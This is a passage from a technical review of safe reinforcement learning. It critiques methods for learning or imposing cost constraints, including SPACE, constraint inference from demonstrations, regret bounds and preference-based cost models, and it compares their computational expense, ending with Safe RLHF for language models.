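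In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher in a simpler highway environment with a reward for movement alone, then had it help a student learn to change lanes in traffic. The cost is a written formula for following too closely. It is zero when the time gap to a nearby vehicle is at least a set threshold, and it rises as the gap shrinks. With a threshold of 2 seconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres would incur a cost of 0.25, because it has three quarters of the distance it needs. Researchers have tried to learn this kind of rule from recordings of German highways, but Huang, Li and colleagues wrote theirs by hand.

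The teacher takes over when the recent cost exceeds a threshold that adapts to the student's record. The algorithm also rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher, and gives this reward more weight as the Lagrange multiplier rises. The student's crash rate was 75% lower and its average speed 6.9% higher than those of an ordinary method that combines PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The ordinary method had no teacher and did not reuse old experience in the same way, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the teacher.

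When cost rises, this method keeps the student closer to the teacher, while SPACE lets the agent move further from the baseline. Following the reference policy (the teacher or baseline) more closely should reduce the cost if that policy is more cautious than the learner, but it makes violations worse if the policy is their source. A designer can find out which case applies by measuring the reference policy's cost, $J_C(\pi_B)$, before choosing a method. SPACE does not use this measurement, so with a cautious baseline it may lose useful guidance just as the agent becomes less safe.

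### Imitating unsafe demonstrations within known limits

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, train a policy without a reward function by copying demonstrations that may break known limits on a vehicle's states and inputs. After each imitation step, their algorithm takes several steps that pull the policy's actions towards the nearest safe ones. The structure is close to PCPO's, but imitation replaces reward, and the constraint applies to every action instead of to an average.

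In a simulated racing task, this reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1%, with lap times as good as those of unconstrained imitation. Penalizing unsafe actions, even with the best penalty weight, left about six times as many episodes with a violation. The method needs extra computation in training, and the engineer must know which actions keep the car in states from which it can remain safe. Cao and Borrelli point out that the conditions of their convergence proof do not hold in the racing task. They attribute the improvement there to the data that the safer policy collected during training.

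An agent may be unable to obey all of its constraints at once, even when they are known. In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026), a car learns from a noisy controller that sometimes gets too close to a pedestrian. With only a limit on acceleration, the car obeyed the limit but hit pedestrians more often than the controller had, because it could not brake hard enough. With an added rule about distance, weighted equally, the car broke each rule less than the controller did but fully obeyed neither. The paper proposes ranking the constraints instead. SPACE ranks its two conditions by putting the cost step last, but a designer with several safety rules still has to decide which ones take priority.

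## The evidence that skipping cost learning saves computation

Yang and colleagues write that SPACE's baseline can keep guiding the agent late in training "without the computational burden of learning a cost function". They cite a paper by Kwon and colleagues for this burden, and in their review of related work they group it with two others on imperfect demonstrations. None of the three papers infers the cost function of a CMDP or compares the computation needed with and without that step.

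### Predicting people who face risk

Kwon and colleagues wanted robots to predict what people do when outcomes are uncertain. The usual noisily rational model applies the exponential rule from maximum-entropy inference to the expected reward of each action, with the same parameter $\beta$. It cannot predict that most people will choose the option with the lower expected reward. The closest it can get is an even split between two options, at $\beta=0$.

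They replaced it with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people respond to distorted rewards and probabilities. A gain of $R$ feels like $R^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ at most 1, and a probability $p$ feels like

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\mu}}{\big(p^{\mu}+(1-p)^{\mu}\big)^{1/\mu}}.$$

When $\mu$ is somewhat below 1, small probabilities seem larger than they are. Losses have their own exponents and an extra weight, so the model has six parameters, while the noisily rational model has only $\beta$.

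One of their tasks shows that a small distortion can change a choice. A person and a robot arm stack cups into a tower. A stable tower earns 20 points, and an unstable one earns 105 but collapses 80% of the time, so its expected reward is 21. With $\alpha=0.9$ and undistorted probabilities, the person values the stable tower at $20^{0.9}\approx 14.8$ and the unstable one at $0.2\times105^{0.9}\approx 13.2$, and so builds the stable tower.

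Kwon and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of the KL divergence between its predictions and people's choices, so lower is better. For the 30 drivers at the yellow light, the risk-aware model scored −5.7 and the noisily rational one −3.3. The risk-aware model's advantage came from the cases where the light turned red only 5% of the time, and the models did about equally well when it turned red 95% of the time. The drivers chose the better option in 93% of trials where the expected rewards were far apart, so they were not answering carelessly.

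Among 50 people who answered questions about the cups online, the scores were −8.7 and −1.3. Ten more people stacked cups with a real robot, and they built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot got in their way less when it used the risk-aware model, and they finished sooner.

This is good evidence about how people choose under risk, but it has little to do with the burden that Yang and colleagues describe. Kwon and colleagues already knew the rewards and probabilities and fitted only the distortions. They used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which proposes random changes to the parameters and tends to keep those that fit the choices better. In the main tests each person made a single decision, so they could check each proposed change by recalculating a short formula. Kwon and colleagues call the approach "computationally efficient".

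In the appendix's test of longer plans, 17 people each played two maze games on 17-by-15 grids. The researchers ran value iteration, which calculates the best total reward available from each square. This is the closest they came to training a policy inside the fit. But the values depend on the maze and its rewards, not on the parameters being fitted, so they can be calculated once and reused throughout the fit. A constraint-learning loop can't reuse one calculation this way, because changing the cost function can change which policy is best.

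### Ranked and weighted demonstrations

The second work in the group does learn an objective, but without a loop. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each state and learns to give higher totals to better-ranked demonstrations. If two clips from the demonstrations get totals of 3 and 5, the predicted probability that the second is better is $e^5/(e^3+e^5)\approx 88\%$. Training adjusts the rewards until such predictions match the ranking.

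Training the reward network is ordinary classification, so it needs no simulator. Policy training happens once, after the reward is fixed. For most of the Atari games they tested, Brown and colleagues trained the reward network for 30,000 steps on 6,000 pairs of clips, then trained a policy for 50 million frames. The policy beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. Learning an objective from poor demonstrations therefore need not involve training policies repeatedly, which counts against a general claim that it requires heavy computation.

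T-REX needs ranked demonstrations. It still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games when the rankings came from paid online workers, who put between 63% and 88% of pairs in the right order. But a baseline policy that always drives equally well produces recordings that differ too little in quality to rank. T-REX also learns a reward, so an engineer who needs a safety limit would have to collect rankings of safety instead of skill.

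Wu and colleagues assume a mixture of optimal and worse demonstrations, some of which have a confidence score for how likely they are to be optimal. In their experiments, 20% of the data had scores. One of their two methods trains a classifier to fill in the missing scores, then uses all the scores as weights in GAIL. Training alternates between the policy and the network that evaluates it, with one policy update per round, so the method never trains a policy to completion to test one guess.

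Wu and colleagues' other method skips the classifier but converges more slowly, so they suggest the method with the classifier when interaction with the environment is resource-intensive. This compares training speed, but only between two ways of using confidence scores.

### SPACE's own timings

The table shows the times per policy update that Yang and colleagues report for SPACE and for PCPO, a similar algorithm without a baseline policy. The last column is SPACE's time multiplied by the number of updates in a full run.

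| Task | PCPO, seconds per update | SPACE, seconds per update | Updates | Full SPACE run, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point gather | 22.1 | 25.2 | 1,200 | 8.4 |
| Point circle | 35.1 | 51.2 | 1,000 | 14.2 |
| Ant gather | 386.9 | 110.5 | 1,500 | 46.0 |
| Ant circle | 148.9 | 94.0 | 2,500 | 65.3 |
| Traffic grid | 105.3 | 91.4 | 200 | 5.1 |
| Bottleneck | 257.7 | 181.1 | 300 | 15.1 |
| Car racing | 993.5 | 971.6 | 600 | 161.9 |

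Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that SPACE takes the same time as the other methods, which shows that using a baseline adds little work to each update. But they gave every method they timed the true cost function, so the timings can't show how much work learning a cost function would add.

They are also rough. The researchers used three machines, and although PCPO and SPACE ran on the same machine within each task, some of the other methods ran on a different one. In Ant gather, PCPO took 3.5 times as long per update as SPACE, even though it calculates one fewer projection. Something other than the algorithm must explain this, perhaps other jobs on the machine or slower simulation.

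The times also exclude training the baseline. In the bottleneck task, the baseline came from PCPO, and a full PCPO run of 300 updates would have taken 21.5 hours, longer than the SPACE run that used the baseline.

### How large the saving could be

The point gather task gives a rough idea of the possible saving. One SPACE run takes 8.4 hours. If an engineer did not know the cost function and used a loop with ten forward steps, each as long as that run, training would take 84 hours.

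The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that every forward step starts from scratch. If $T_1$ is the time for one full training run, $K$ the number of forward steps, and $f$ the fraction of a full run that each later step needs, the total is

$$T=T_1\,\big[1+(K-1)f\big].$$

With $K=10$ and $f=1$, this gives the 84 hours. If a warm start cuts each later step to a tenth of a full run, the total falls to 16 hours. If the loop has 1,000 forward steps and each later step needs a thousandth of a full run, the total is about 17 hours. So with good warm starts, the loop might only double the training time.

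The figure could be higher or lower under other assumptions. Ten rounds is an arbitrary choice. Liu and colleagues say the loop in their benchmark continues until the policy matches the expert, so the number of rounds isn't known in advance. The formula also leaves out the time spent updating the cost network, and it assumes that a policy trains as quickly under a guessed cost function without a baseline as SPACE does with both the true cost and a baseline. Pooling demonstrations from ten tasks, which helps keep a learned constraint from being too strict, would require ten forward steps per round and, without warm starts, raise the total from 84 hours to 840.

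The same tenfold increase matters much more in the racing game. SPACE processed about 2,000 environment steps per second in point gather but only about ten per second in the game, where the agent has to interpret images. Ten full forward steps in the game would take 67 days. An engineer might tolerate the increase in point gather but would need a warm start or another method for the game.

Published run times for constraint learning are a reason for some caution about the whole estimate. The simplified method of Hugessen and colleagues used 5 million environment steps and about half a day of machine time per seed. SPACE's point gather run used 60 million steps, because each of its 1,200 updates needed 50,000 new steps. The tasks and machines differ, so we can't tell from these figures which approach needs less computation. But they do show that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm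 can matter as much as the extra loop, since the method of Hugessen and colleagues reuses old experience and SPACE discards it after every update.

Skipping cost learning should still save computation when the task and learning algorithm are the same, because both approaches have to train a policy under a constraint and one also has to learn the constraint. But the saving could be anywhere from a small fraction of the training time to many times the training time, and Yang and colleagues did not run the direct comparison that would narrow that range.

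### Spreading the expense over several tasks

A learned cost function can be worth the computation if several agents use it. In the point gather example, suppose the loop takes 84 hours and produces a policy for the first task. If nine similar tasks share the safety rule, training under the learned cost adds 8.4 hours for each. The total for all ten tasks is about 160 hours, or 16 per task. Repeating the inference for every task would take 840 hours.

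Reusing a learned cost function does not remove the policy training. *ILCL* (2025), which learns logical rules about how events unfold over time, tested its constraints in 18 new environments across three tasks, and each environment needed its own constrained policy. Reuse is also no reason to learn a cost function that someone has already written down, because the written version works for all ten tasks too and takes a total of 84 hours instead of 160. Reuse helps only when nobody has the rule, because it can then be inferred once instead of repeatedly.

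A learned constraint might still make later training faster than the original rule would. Qadri and colleagues point out that there are fewer policies to search when the constraint already excludes states from which failure is unavoidable. Those states depend on the vehicle, so the faster search helps most in tasks where the vehicle stays the same.

### An experiment that would measure it

A fair test would use the same task, machine and constrained learning algorithm throughout. One group of agents would train with the true cost function and no baseline, and a second with the true cost function and a baseline, as in SPACE. A third would infer the cost function from demonstrations, using the same algorithm for its forward steps, once with warm starts and once without. A fourth would train with the learned cost function from the start, which would separate the computation needed to learn a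 cost function from the computation needed to train with it.

The demonstrations would have to come from a near-optimal policy that obeys the limit, and SPACE should use that same policy as its baseline. If the baseline broke the constraint, the third group would learn the wrong rule, and its running time would be of little use for comparison. The experimenters should also count the time needed to produce the demonstrating policy. In a simulated test, they usually train it with the true cost function, so producing it may take as long as the SPACE run itself.

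Experimenters should measure the time each method takes to produce a policy that reaches a chosen reward with its true cost within the limit. Timing a fixed number of updates would favour methods whose updates take little computation. Experimenters should count runs that never reach the target as failures and also report tuning runs, since each is a full training run.

Timings from the same machine may not be comparable if the methods are implemented differently. *LOCU* (2026), which presents an algorithm for problems with several constraints, compares training times on a single desktop computer, but warns that a rival method uses existing solver libraries while LOCU's calculations run in Python. The experiment should therefore share as much code between groups as possible.

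It should also report environment steps alongside hours, because methods can rank differently on the two measures. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that PPO often reached strong performance in fewer hours than SAC, even though it learns less from each step. PPO was collecting experience from 2,048 simulated environments at once, an advantage it would not have on a single real car.

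The citation of Kwon and colleagues suggests that the burden in question is learning the baseline's objective. A second, smaller experiment would test this version of the claim. Two agents would receive the same known constraint and the same recordings. One would stay near the baseline, as SPACE does, while the other would learn an objective from ranked recordings, as T-REX does, and add it to its reward. The second agent's extra work would be one round of classification, which could require little computation compared with training the policy.

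Any such test should measure the quality of the learned constraint as well as the time. Zhang and colleagues, who describe the constrained training inside ICRL as computationally expensive, compared the safety of learned constraints with that of the true one in four simulated mazes. A planner found a path through the cells that each constraint allowed, and a simple controller followed it. With the true constraint, the controller was in a forbidden area for 2.8% of time steps on average, because it sometimes clipped corners. The figure was 7.5% with the constraint learned by their own method and 18% with the one from ICSDICE. The planner did the same kind of search on the same size of grid each time, so a comparison of planning times would have missed the difference.

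## When the constraint is only partly known

Many projects have more than recordings but less than a complete written cost function. The engineer may be able to measure costs without having a formula for them, or may have some of the rules in writing. Sometimes the rules are known but the reward is not, and sometimes people can say which of two runs was safer. In each case, the engineer has less to infer.

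### Costs that can be measured but not written down

When a passenger can signal a rough ride by pressing a button, the agent estimates the cost by averaging the presses and doesn't need to solve an inverse problem. The difficulty is staying within the limit before the averages are reliable.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with DOPE+, an algorithm for tasks with finitely many states and actions. DOPE+ estimates the cost of each action as its average observed cost plus two allowances, one for noise in the observations and one for uncertainty about where the action leads. To encourage exploration, it also overestimates the reward of actions it has rarely tried. A linear program then finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

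In the driving example, suppose the car knows the road and knows that only braking has a cost. After 100 uses of the brake, the average cost is 1 and the allowance for noise is 0.3. The car plans as if braking cost 1.3, so it brakes at no more than 31% of bends instead of the ideal 40%. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so after 10,000 uses it is 0.03 and the car can brake at up to 39% of bends.

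At first the allowances are so large that no policy seems to meet the limit, so DOPE+ begins by running a baseline policy. It must know the baseline's expected cost $J_C(\pi_B)$, and this cost must be strictly below the limit. The difference, $h_C-J_C(\pi_B)$, is the safety margin. For episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and average costs between 0 and 1 per step, a sufficient number of baseline episodes is of order

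$$\frac{H^3S^2A}{\big(h_C-J_C(\pi_B)\big)^2}.$$

After that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost within the limit. A single episode can still exceed it by bad luck. The regret is the total reward lost over $K$ episodes compared with running the best permitted policy from the start. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with $K$, it is at most of order

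$$\frac{H^{2.5}\,S\sqrt{AK}}{h_C-J_C(\pi_B)}.$$

Halving the safety margin therefore doubles the regret bound and quadruples the baseline phase. In the driving example, a driver who never brakes has a margin of 2, while one who brakes at 38% of bends has a margin of 0.1. The second driver earns more reward but must drive 400 times as many episodes before the car can try anything else. A cautious baseline can be more useful here than a skilful one that comes close to the limit.

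In a test with three states ($S$), 30 steps per episode ($H$) and 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret than its predecessor DOPE, and neither broke the limit. However, one term in the printed allowance is $10^4H^2S^2$ times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. Even after 200,000 visits, this term would exceed 400 per step, so no policy would have qualified. The experiment presumably used smaller allowances than the proof requires.

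DOPE+'s linear program also grows with the number of states. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, avoid this when the rewards, costs and transitions are linear in a set of known features. Their algorithm runs the safe policy only when even its most cautious alternative fails the pessimistic test, and the number of such episodes grows logarithmically with $K$. They assume a known cost function for simplicity, but say that extending the analysis to unknown, noisy costs is straightforward.

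Without a known safe policy, the agent has no known safe way to gather its first data. Recent papers therefore allow early violations and limit their total. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) assumes only that a safe policy exists, not that the agent knows it. Its cost limit applies at each step, so a low cost later can't offset a high cost earlier. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows unsafe policies during an initial estimation phase. With high probability, the policies after that phase are safe, so the total violation stops growing.

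Allowing less violation means losing more reward and needing more data. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) tightens the limit at first and relaxes it as learning proceeds, which keeps the total violation nearly constant. Its bound on regret, the reward lost while learning, grows with the number of episodes $K$ as $K^{5/6}$ instead of $\sqrt K$. After a million episodes, that is a factor of 100 if the constants are equal. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the number of episodes needed to find a good policy, both when a small violation is allowed and when none is. The bound for no violation is larger by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $\zeta$ measures how much room the limit leaves. With $H=100$ and $\zeta=10$, this factor is 100.

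These guarantees depend on the observed costs being right on average. If a tired passenger stops pressing the button, the average observed cost falls further below the true cost while the allowance for noise keeps shrinking, so the car drives more roughly.

### Inferring only the unwritten rules

An engineer may have the speed limit in writing but not the gap that experienced drivers keep when merging. The engineer can put the written rules into the nominal model and infer only the rest. Scobee and Sastry add a rule by deleting the actions it forbids from each state. In a deterministic world, they then delete any action that leads to a state with no legal actions, repeating this until no such actions remain. The greedy search can start from this model.

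Suppose there are 20 candidate rules, which can form about a million combinations. If 12 of them are already written down, the other eight can form only 256. The greedy search never examines every combination, but it still has less work to do because it doesn't have to score or select the written rules. The demonstrations then need to provide evidence about only the other eight.

Methods that use the conditions for a constrained optimum benefit similarly. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* gives known and unknown constraints separate multipliers. In the earlier example, a robot heads for position 10 but stops at 6. If the engineer has already entered a wall at 6, a multiplier of 8 on the wall explains the stop, so the learner does not need to add another constraint. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*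 (2020) also divides the known constraints into those that all tasks share and those specific to one task, such as its start and goal.

The model should also include physical limits. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume known dynamics and control limits. Their method uses trajectories that would have done the task better than the demonstrator's to recover a part of the forbidden region that is guaranteed to be forbidden. If the model left out the limit on engine power, some of those better trajectories would be impossible rather than unsafe, and the guarantee would fail.

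A mistaken written rule can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose the bridge in the three-road example has reopened, but the engineer's list still bans it. Of ten drivers, seven take the bridge, three take the ring road and none take the hill road. Without the ban, the greedy method would infer no rules, because the hill road falls just short of the threshold. With the ban, the seven bridge crossings have probability zero, and adding rules can't raise it.

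The engineer might discard those seven recordings as violations of the outdated rule. The hill road would then pass the threshold, and since none of the three remaining drivers took it, the method would wrongly forbid it too.

A written rule that is too loose is easier to repair than one that is too strict. If the list gives a speed limit of 120 km/h and the real limit is 100, the learner can infer the stricter limit from the demonstrations. If the list says 80, every recording at 90 contradicts the model. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) explicitly assumes that demonstrations satisfy all known constraints. An engineer can check this assumption beforehand by testing each recording against each written rule, but the check will miss a false rule that no recording breaks.

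### A known constraint with an unknown reward

In driving, the rules may be written down even though nobody has a formula for driving well. In *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) infer the reward from demonstrations and impose predefined hard constraints on the new agent, even if the demonstrator did not obey them.

The method assumes that the demonstrator chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the best total reward available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The ratio between two actions' probabilities then reveals the difference between their values. Subtracting the value of what follows leaves the difference in immediate reward:

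$$R(s,a)-R(s,b)=\ln\frac{\pi_E(a|s)}{\pi_E(b|s)}-\gamma\big(V_a-V_b\big),$$

where $V_a$ and $V_b$ are the best expected values from the next step onwards. In a task with a definite end, the algorithm starts at the last decision, where nothing follows and the probabilities alone give the reward gap. It then works backwards, solving a small set of linear equations for each state. It never has to solve the task again for each new guess at the reward.

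To choose the new agent's actions, the algorithm learns a second value function that considers only permitted actions at every future step. Suppose changing lanes earns 1 now and leads to a state where the only rewarding move, worth 5, is forbidden. Staying in lane earns 2 now and 1 later. An agent that checked the rules only when it acted would expect a total of 6 from changing lanes, so it would change lanes and end up with 1. The constrained value function assigns 1 to changing lanes and 3 to staying, so the new agent stays in lane.

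Kalweit and colleagues tested this on lane changes in a traffic simulator. The demonstrator was an agent trained without a keep-right rule, and the new agent had to move right whenever there was a gap of at least 20 seconds. After training on 50,000 recorded samples, the new agent broke no rule in any test scenario and drove only slightly slower than the demonstrator. The algorithm removes forbidden actions, so zero violations mainly confirm that the rule was enforced. The small loss of speed is better evidence that the inferred reward was useful. Performance also held up with only 1,000 samples, about half an hour of driving.

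The paper's timings come from a different test, on a 32-by-32 grid without constraints. The version given the transition probabilities took 1.77 minutes, and the version that learned from samples took 21 minutes. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which repeatedly solves the task for its current reward, took 8.08 hours, about 270 times as long as the first and 23 times as long as the second. These timings show how much time repeated planning can add to reward inference, but they do not measure the time needed to infer a constraint.

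That timing test used 1.7 million transitions, and its data matched the method's assumption about how demonstrators choose. With 256 or fewer short demonstrations, a neural-network version of the maximum-entropy method generalised better. The inferred reward can also incorporate a rule the demonstrator was already following, as in the earlier two-action example.

### Learning a cost function from people's judgements

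People who cannot state a rule can often say which of two runs was safer. The Bradley–Terry model can learn costs from these comparisons, using the same formula that T-REX uses for rewards, except that the run with the lower total cost is more likely to be judged safer. In the same model, a label of "safe" or "unsafe" works as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit. As with T-REX, the program can finish fitting the cost function to recorded runs before it trains a policy.

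In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask people to sort demonstrations into groups such as good, bad and very bad. Their algorithm proposes a change to the set of constraints or their penalties, recalculates how well the result explains the groups, and keeps or rejects the change. Each proposal requires only the recorded demonstrations.

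They compared this with the soft-constraint loop of Gaurav and colleagues on HalfCheetah and Ant. Inference took 3,298 and 3,165 seconds with the new method, and 20,650 and 22,703 with the loop. The paper calls this an order of magnitude faster, but it is six to seven times faster. The new method also placed the hidden boundary much more accurately, but its data gave it an advantage. It received 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, while the loop received 200 supposedly good ones, some of which broke the rule. Producing bad demonstrations is easy in simulation but may be unacceptable on a road.

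A ranking does not show how much worse one run is than another. In a navigation task with penalties of 10 and 100 for two regions, Papadimitriou and Brown therefore asked for the relative sizes of the gaps between groups. This improved the estimates, but tuning the method to match those gaps required repeating the inference for several candidate settings.

The missing sizes matter because a soft constraint limits an average. Suppose nine runs cost 10 each and a tenth costs 200, for an average of 29 against a limit of 20. A model that assigns the tenth run a cost of 40 still ranks every run correctly and labels the tenth one unsafe. But it puts the average at 13, which is below the limit, so training under that model would not correct the agent.

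Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, call this risk underestimation and try to reduce it with a "dead zone". Training pushes the cost of unsafe runs above a positive number $\delta$, not just above the limit. The table gives the true costs of the policies they trained on four robot tasks. The segment method learns from labels on short pieces of runs.

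| Task and cost limit | True cost function | Bradley–Terry model | Segment labels | Dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 8.2 | 18.5 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 20.1 | 34.9 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 4.3 | 37.5 |
| Walker, 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

With the ordinary model, costs rose well above the limit on the three navigation tasks but not on Walker, where the agent also earned more reward than with the dead-zone method. Segment labels made the agent too cautious, and on the Goal task it earned a reward of 5.8, compared with 23.4 with the dead-zone method. One likely reason is that labeling a whole segment unsafe can include harmless steps near a dangerous one.

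The dead zone does not fully solve the problem. At $\delta=0.1$ the correction was too weak, and at $\delta=2$ the agent became too cautious. During policy training, the algorithm adjusts $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share, but that share does not measure how severe the violations are. The algorithm also needs new labels during this training. Without them, the cost on the Goal task was 22.7, above the limit. Li and colleagues assume that the labels contain no errors or inconsistencies. That assumption is unlikely to hold when people judge borderline cases.

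### Cost models for language models

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this approach to language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, Safe RLHF adds a separate cost model for harm. It uses PPO and a Lagrange multiplier to train the language model to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit.

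Training also penalises the language model for moving far from a reference model, so the reference model is the baseline policy. The cost comes from people's labels, so the reference model does not have to be safe, and the program never has to infer a rule from the reference model's answers.

Later work changes either the constraint or the training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a probabilistic safety guarantee. But its plots of harm against helpfulness use the paper's own trained cost model, so they cannot show harms that the cost model does not detect. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against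 cost during generation.

Li and colleagues also tried their dead-zone method on a language model with about a billion parameters. It won 82.1% of comparisons on harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and did slightly better on helpfulness. Another language model judged the answers, so the test provides little evidence of how people would rate them.

Safe RLHF needs separate labels for helpfulness and harm. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that real preferences mix several objectives in unknown proportions. If people choose the answer they prefer, they may choose a harmful one because it is useful, and a cost model trained on those choices could then give that answer a low cost.
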